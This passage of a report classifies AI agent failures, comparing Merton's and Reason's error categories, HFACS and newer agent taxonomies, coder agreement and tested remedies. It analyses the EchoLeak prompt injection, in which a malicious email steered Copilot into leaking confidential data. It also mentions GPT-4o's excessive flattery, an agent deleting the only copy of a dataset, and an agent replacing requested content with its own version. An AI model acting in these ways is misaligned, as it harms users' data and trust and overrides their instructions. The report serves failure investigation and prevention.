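- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, the tools and the information available. For instance, a tool may be temporarily unavailable, or a web page may contain false information.
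- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handled the task. They are closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors help to produce them.

They divide the cognitive errors among four functions. Their example is an agent that adds a payment service to a website. It fails at *observation* if it overlooks code that already does part of the job, and at *understanding* if it doesn't realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It fails at *decision-making* if it builds its own form for card numbers when the payment service offers a safer one, and at *action execution* if it leaves out the error-handling code.

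These functions come close to Merton's phases of appraising the situation, choosing a course and executing it, although Merton listed inference about the future separately. They match Reason's types less well, because Ezell and colleagues put inadequate memory capacity under observation and forgetting a goal under decision-making, while Reason might call both lapses.

Cognitive errors have been described as observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, but an investigator often has to infer which cognitive function failed. If an agent builds a website without error-handling code, for example, it could have executed its plan poorly, or it could have decided that the website didn't need the code.

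For each kind of factor, Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help:

| Record | Examples |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text the agent read, written reasoning, actions, and what went into and out of each part of the scaffolding |
| System documentation and access | The exact model version, random seeds and other settings, a log of recent changes, and access to the system for reruns |
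| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it |

Some of this information is too private or commercially sensitive for a public report, so they recommend that developers include a limited set of it in every report and share the rest only with investigators who request it. That only works if the records still exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. An organisation that discovers an incident two months later may find few records left.

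Even with complete records, an investigator may not be able to establish the cause of a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its own system, but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

### EchoLeak's two explanations

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential information from Microsoft's Copilot. They identified a system factor and a contextual factor from public facts alone. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding didn't catch the email's hidden instructions or stop the information from leaving. The contextual factor was that an outsider could put text into an inbox that Copilot read.

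The cognitive error remained uncertain, and the two possible explanations lead to different labels. If Copilot failed to distinguish the email's commands from the user's, it probably made a rule-based mistake, because following instructions is a good rule when they come from the user. Merton's source would be error if something in the prompt marked the text as an email from outside, and ignorance if nothing did. If Copilot recognised the commands as an outsider's and had instructions not to obey them, it committed a violation. If it also foresaw the leak, none of Merton's sources applies.

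To choose between the explanations, Ezell and colleagues want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. A line such as "this email wants me to look up a password" in the reasoning would suggest that Copilot had identified the email as the source of the command. If the source doesn't appear in the reasoning, both explanations remain possible.

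Microsoft could then rerun the attack on the old version, with every line of the email clearly marked as untrusted. If Copilot stopped following the email's commands, a rule-based mistake would be a much more likely explanation. If it still followed them, clearer marking would be a poor repair, and it would be better to train the model to give such commands less authority or to block the information from leaving. This test extends the case study, and Ezell and colleagues did not run it.

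### Doubts that logs and replays remove

Complete logs answer questions about what text reached the model and what it wrote, while replays answer questions about what would change its behaviour. The two together still leave some gaps:

| Question | What complete logs can show | What replays can add | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have the crucial fact? | Whether the fact was in the context window | Whether adding or removing it changes the action | Whether the model used the fact in the original run |
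| What was its plan? | Any plan it wrote | Whether its actions usually follow that plan | A plan it never wrote down |
| Was it following a familiar rule? | Any rule it cited | Whether it acts differently when the case looks less familiar | Which rule, if several would produce the same action |
| Did it foresee the harm? | Any mention of the harm | Whether an explicit warning changes the action | What it foresaw if it wrote nothing |

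A replay is only as reliable as the investigator's reconstruction of the original conditions. The developer may have withdrawn the model or changed the scaffolding, and websites the agent visited may have changed. Logs also don't capture everything. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which might not show that the user agreed to share data in an earlier session.

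Even a perfect reconstruction shows what the agent tends to do, and the investigator has to work back from that to a single run. Suppose the agent deletes the dataset in 18 of 20 replays, but in only 1 of 20 when she adds a note that the folder is the only copy. If the note never makes a deletion more likely, the share of deletions that it prevents is

(18 − 1) / 18 ≈ 94%

So the missing note very probably made the difference in the original run. If the counts were 10 and 5, the share would be 50%, and she couldn't say whether the note would have saved the data that day. (With only 20 runs in each set, both shares are rough estimates.)

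Replays with and without a deadline can likewise help to separate immediacy of interest from simple neglect.

Whether the agent foresaw the loss is the hardest thing to establish. If it mentions the risk to the data in 15 of 20 replays, it was clearly able to foresee the loss, but the original run may have been like the other five. If the original reasoning doesn't mention the risk, the loss could have been either permitted (foreseen and allowed) or unanticipated. The investigator can then only report how often the agent mentions the risk in replays and leave the label for the original run undetermined.

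## Agreement between classifiers and usefulness for prevention

Two investigators with the same logs and replays can still choose different labels. If one calls the lost dataset a slip and the other a mistake, they will also recommend different fixes. A classification scheme is therefore of limited use for prevention until people who apply it separately usually choose the same label.

### Correcting agreement for chance

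Kappa compares the agreement two coders reached with the agreement they would have reached by handing out the same labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 agent failures "error" and the other 10 "other", and agree on 88 of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "error" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "other" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33.

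The two coders agreed on 88 of the 100 failures, labeling 84 "error" and 4 "other". At least one coder chose "other" for 16 failures, and they agreed on only a quarter of those. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

If most cases fall into one category, that category can hide this kind of disagreement. This is a particular risk with Merton's broad heading of "error". A study that didn't divide Reason's mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones would have the same problem.

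Kappa can also look too low when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each label one of 100 failures a lapse, but they pick different ones. They agree on the other 98, yet kappa is slightly below zero because chance agreement is just over 98%. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) got negative kappas despite very high agreement in one part of her analysis, and used other measures there. A study should therefore report both kappa and how often coders used each label.

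### Agreement on human-error categories

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a scheme for coding accidents that builds on Reason's work and is widely used in aviation. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes how analysts start with the errors and violations of the people directly involved, then work up through four levels to find contributing conditions, including supervision and the organisation. HFACS has 18 or 19 categories, depending on the version.

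In Ergai's study, 125 coders with similar HFACS training sorted 95 causes taken from real accident and incident reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the level and 0.67 for the category. Both values count as "substantial" under a common convention that uses that label for 0.61 to 0.80.

Later, 59 coders sorted the same causes again, which showed how often people agreed with themselves. These are the results for the five categories at the lowest level, with a rough translation into plainer terms:

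| HFACS category | Roughly covers | Kappa between coders | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | Slips and lapses | 0.56 | 71% |
| Decision error | Mistakes | 0.46 | 63% |
| Perceptual error | Misjudging what one sees or hears | 0.72 | 83% |
| Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking | 0.76 | 84% |
| Exceptional violation | Isolated rule-breaking | 0.63 | 81% |

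Agreement was lowest for decision error and skill-based error, the two categories closest to Reason's main distinction. For one of the 95 causes, 66% of coders chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error, so two coders picked at random would have agreed only about 53% of the time. Many coders also changed their own answers between sessions, so differences of opinion between coders can't fully explain the disagreement. Coders agreed more on violations, and their disagreements there were often about whether a violation was routine or exceptional.

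Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) call HFACS "a reliable method" in their published article on this study. The overall figures support that, but the choice between a slip and a mistake, which investigators of agent failures often have to make, is one of the least reliable parts of the scheme.

The coders in the study also worked under favourable conditions. Ergai and colleagues included five causes for each of the 19 categories, so no category held most of the cases and coders would agree by chance only about 5% of the time. The coders also received causes that somebody had already identified, whereas an investigator with an agent's trace first has to find the cause. Two investigators may therefore classify different steps without realising it.

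Results elsewhere vary a good deal:

- *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covers 523 accidents in the air force of the Republic of China (Taiwan) between 1978 and 2002. Kappa for its 18 categories ranged from 0.44 to 0.83.
- Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, had three trained analysts classify 1,137 disruptions to the work of a trauma centre. Kappa was 0.68.
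- *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists. Both groups had low agreement on categories.

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. It was higher when coders had more training and when researchers had changed the framework less. (Wiegmann and Shappell devised HFACS, so tests by other people are especially valuable.)

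All of these figures come from a scheme in Reason's tradition, so they do not show how consistently people would apply Merton's categories. There appears to be no agreement figure for sorting agent failures by those categories. Coders would probably disagree most about the boundary between ignorance and error, and nobody has shown that the rule suggested earlier for drawing it would make them agree.

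### Agreement on agents' traces

Annotators reached a much higher kappa, 0.88, with MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), the best-known taxonomy built from agents' own records. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* introduced MAST in 2025 and identified 14 ways of failing by analysing 150 traces from systems in which several agents work together.

That agreement is impressive, but expert annotators had also guided the development of the categories. Shared preparation can raise agreement a lot. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged which software projects counted as agent systems, and their first round gave a kappa of 0.32. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, the next round gave 0.83. A high kappa between people who have worked on the definitions together shows that agreement is possible,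 but not how well a newcomer would do with only the written definitions.

Agreement can be low even among experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged how agents had failed to coordinate on shared puzzles. Their kappa was only 0.40 for whether the agents had based their work on shared, confirmed information. Many of these failures involve something an agent didn't do, such as confirming the layout before moving, and annotators may find it hard to agree on how much confirmation was necessary.

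Language models can label far more traces than people can, but they are not yet reliable substitutes. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and the models still disagreed about the detailed cause. A final answer contains little evidence about why it is wrong, so some disagreement is expected. In about 75% of the failures in that study, the agent returned a plausible-looking but unusable response with no error message.

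Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, gave models the record of the run as well. The best, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time. Bi and colleagues say models tend to confuse symptoms with causes. When they converted each trace into a structured graph and had a model check for specific kinds of failure, accuracy on their own dataset rose to between 28% and 54%. But they created that dataset by inserting failures from their own taxonomy into successful runs. The result shows that a model can recognise those failures, but not whether the taxonomy covers the ones that agents produce by themselves.

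### What the newer taxonomies add

Merton and Reason both start with an actor, but some agent failures are hard to assign to one. MAST groups its 14 failure types into faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. Only some of these types would be errors by a particular agent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities badly. In one, an agent had the right view but gave it up when the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Reason's categories could describe each agent's part in the failure, perhaps as a rule-based mistake of trusting colleagues too readily, but not the arrangement that made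 the mistake likely. His idea of latent failures comes close to describing that arrangement.

The remaining case shows that MAST has gaps too. The agents settled on a compromise near the middle of their estimates, which did not match any single MAST category in the paper's analysis. The closest category covers agents that interpret the same target differently.

Faults in the surrounding software are another category to add. Shah and colleagues studied 385 faults from 40 software projects, mostly by reading problem reports together with the changes that fixed them. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a *data schema mismatch*, in which one component produces data in a form that another doesn't accept. The second, at 22%, was *dependency drift*, a change in outside software that the project relies on. If an agent deleted the wrong folder because a file-listing tool had changed the order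 of its columns, "ignorance" and "rule-based mistake" could both describe what the agent did, but "dependency drift" would identify what the laboratory has to repair.

Shah and colleagues also keep separate lists for the type of fault, its symptoms and its root cause, which avoids much of the confusion between causes and symptoms. For example, they trace one group of errors in a model's responses to a fault in its configuration, and that fault to ambiguous settings. But their sample only includes problems that developers reported in the software, so it provides little evidence about agents that reason badly while all their software works. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 84% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding problems of meaning and of coordination between agents.

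Most of the other taxonomies mix causes with symptoms. Bi and colleagues sort failures by where they appear in a trace. The last column below is this report's own analysis, which uses Merton's and Reason's definitions to compare six of Bi and colleagues' ten categories with the older schemes.

| Category | What happens | Nearest older category |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient context | Essential information is missing from the model's input | Merton's ignorance |
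| Context miss | The agent overlooks information in its history | Merton's error, or Reason's lapse |
| Action mismatch | The action contradicts the reasoning before it | Reason's slip |
| Instruction unfollowing | The output departs from the instructions | Lapse, mistake or violation |
| Step loop | The agent repeats steps for no good reason | None, because this is a symptom |
| Execution failure | A tool or command stops with an error | None, because the fault may be in the tool |

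The first two rows make almost the same distinction as Merton's between ignorance and error, in terms that an investigator can check against the context window. "Instruction unfollowing" is much less helpful for identifying causes, because the label would cover instructions that the agent lost, misunderstood or deliberately ignored.

Taxonomies can also mislead readers by using the same name for different kinds of failure. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use "domain rule violation" for any failure to apply the rules of a task correctly, including cases where the agent wrongly tells a customer that a permitted change is forbidden. Such cases are not violations by Reason's definition. When they gave a model the rule without the surrounding material, it usually applied the rule correctly, so many of these failures were probably errors.

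Song and colleagues reach one of Reason's distinctions by a different method. They divided each task into small pieces and recorded the first one that failed. When an agent had to change a flight booking, they separated judging whether the airline's rules allowed the change from making the change. An agent that misjudges the rules has a bad plan, while one that judges correctly but changes the wrong booking has carried out a good plan badly. They separated the two because these failures need different repairs.

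Albayaydh and colleagues tried to combine such schemes by merging more than sixty categories from the papers they reviewed into six clusters. They are somewhat reassured that independent teams had drawn similar boundaries, but they accept that another team might draw them differently.

Merging also grouped failures that need different checks. It combined inventing a tool's name with calling a tool the wrong number of times, because both concern choosing which tool to use. A program could catch an invented name by checking it against a list, but that check would miss an unnecessary call to a real tool. One of the six clusters covers problems with the validity of benchmarks, which aren't agent failures.

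The number of traces limits what a taxonomy can include. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed categories, then measured how many of those would have turned up in smaller samples:

| Failed runs sampled | Detailed categories found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all the broad categories. The rarest detailed categories included agents agreeing with each other too readily and agents refusing to revise their views. If other taxonomies are similar, the 142 failed runs in *Aegis* are probably enough to find its broad groups but may not include some rare failures.

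### Whether a label explains anything

Even if classifiers agree on a label, it may not explain the failure. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in 2003 that classifying an error can relabel it without explaining it. Suppose an investigator says that the disk-space agent deleted the dataset because it made a rule-based mistake, and her only evidence of the mistake is that the agent deleted something it shouldn't have. She has added a technical term but no information about the cause. Merton had complained about the same kind of circular reasoning in explanations that appeal to ignorance.

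Two years before Dekker's article, Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti questioned whether observers can reliably identify errors. They discussed air traffic control, where an action that looks like an error from outside may be a controller's deliberate way of managing a problem. Similarly, an agent could ignore a tool's recommended command for a good reason that a coder doesn't see. If coders count different actions as errors, agreeing on the types of error doesn't resolve that disagreement.

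In 2020, Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze argued that Reason's "Swiss cheese" model remains useful despite its critics. In this model, an accident happens when gaps in several layers of protection line up. Their defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks Reason blamed accidents only on the person who made the last error. HFACS also asks analysts to look beyond that person. But neither point fully answers Dekker, because "inadequate supervision" can be as empty a label as "slip" if the analyst can't say what the supervisor should have done and why it would have helped.

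The dispute is largely about whether a label makes a claim that could prove false. Calling an error a "rule-based mistake" makes such a claim if it means that the agent will stop making the error when the situation looks less familiar. The altered riddles were a test of this kind of prediction. Calling an error "ignorance" implies that the agent will act differently if it has the missing fact. Dekker's criticism applies to a label if the investigator doesn't test such a prediction or at least look for independent evidence of it in the trace.

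Many of the newer categories are also of limited use for prevention. The label "step loop" may help an investigator find similar traces, but the investigator can't tell from it what would stop the agent from repeating itself.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Aviation researchers have a method, the Human Factors Intervention Matrix, for finding fixes for each category of error. It pairs each HFACS category with possible changes to the organisation, the people, the technology, the task and the surroundings. Analysts then judge each proposal by its cost, acceptability, feasibility, effectiveness and sustainability. For a slip in the disk-space case, they might consider a different deletion tool as well as a better model. The matrix helps people think of options, but they still have to test whether those options work.

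*Aegis* provides one of the more direct tests for agents. Song and colleagues changed the tools in five simulated workplaces, such as an airline and a medical records office, and left the agent and its model alone. The table adds up their counts for GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks:

| Failure | Change to the tools | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't find information it needed | Show what it hasn't seen yet, such as how many records remain | 13 | 2 |
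| It lost track of where it was | State the new location after each move | 3 | 1 |
| It processed a tool's results wrongly | Do common sorting and calculations in the tool | 14 | 6 |
| It applied the task's rules wrongly | Reject forbidden actions and mark permitted ones | 4 | 4 |
| It didn't follow the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |
| It ran out of turns or text | Run the likely next step in advance | 12 | 8 |
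| **Total** | | **53** | **32** |

Song and colleagues designed the changes after studying failures on these same tasks, which makes the results look better than they would on other tasks. Across all three models, success rates improved by an average of 11.8% on the studied tasks and 7.0% on new ones. Some of the counts are also so small that a change, such as a fall from three failures to one, could easily be luck.

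The medical tasks show how a diagnosis can lead to a repair. A tool returned only part of a patient's history, and the agent often didn't know that more records existed, which is ignorance in Merton's terms. Once the tools showed more of the records, failures to find information fell from 10 to 0. But the agent then read much more text, and four tasks failed because it reached the limit. Total failures in that workplace fell from 11 to 5. Repairing one cause can expose another, so counting only the failures in the repaired category would exaggerate the benefit.

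Failures to follow instructions on the airline and retail tasks similarly rose from zero to five after the changes. Song and colleagues think other failures had kept these from appearing earlier. For example, an agent that never finds the right booking doesn't reach the step where it could misunderstand what the customer wants done with it.

The next table pairs the older categories with possible remedies for agents. The pairings are new to this report. "Tested" means that researchers measured the remedy's effect on failures that seem to fit the category, though they did not use these categories.

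| Category | Possible remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Let a tool do calculations that the model can do but sometimes gets wrong | Tested by Song and colleagues, with fewer failures |
| Slip | Compare each command with the written plan before running it | Plausible |
| Lapse | Restore lost instructions after compaction | Tested by Chen, with no failures afterwards |
| Rule-based mistake | Mark the exceptions to a rule in the tool's output | Tested by Song and colleagues, with no clear effect on the number of rule failures |
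| Knowledge-based mistake | Have several agents build rival explanations before one acts | Proposed but not tested |
| Violation | Block forbidden actions in the tool | Tested by Song and colleagues together with marked exceptions, so the separate effect is unknown |
| Ignorance | Show the agent which information it has not yet seen | Tested by Song and colleagues, with fewer failures |
| Immediacy of interest | Relax the deadline, or say what the agent must not sacrifice | Plausible |
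| Basic values | Write exceptions into the rule | Plausible |
| Public prediction | Update the forecast after people have responded to it | Plausible |

Merton's "error" is missing from the table because it has no single remedy. A misread folder list and a mistyped path both count as error, but the laboratory would repair them differently. Reason's categories are a better guide to choosing a repair, but his scheme has no separate entry for ignorance, which has one of the clearer test results in the table.

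The evidence for the calculation remedy is fairly direct. A model that got sums wrong during a task consistently got the same sums right when Song and colleagues gave it only the numbers it needed. It could do the arithmetic, so the other material in its context window seems to have caused the errors. "Slip" is therefore a reasonable label when the agent planned the right calculation. A remedy marked "plausible" in the table only follows from the definition of its category, and the *TuringSpace* results on longer reasoning are a reason not to assume that it will work.

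Some repairs prevent a failure without anyone having to classify it. A tool that calculates an average prevents a wrong result whether the agent would have miscopied a number or used the wrong formula. A tool that blocks deletion of the only copy of a dataset protects it whether the deletion would have been a slip, a mistake or a violation. An organisation that can easily make such a change may not need to agree on the right label.

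It will need the label when no such change is available. Song and colleagues had no remedy for agents that didn't follow the user's instructions. One agent had to create a file with specific content but filled it with its own interpretation. If it had lost the instruction, restoring the text would help. If it had misunderstood, the user would need to be clearer or the agent would need to ask. If it had understood and decided that its own version was better, neither repair would be likely to work.
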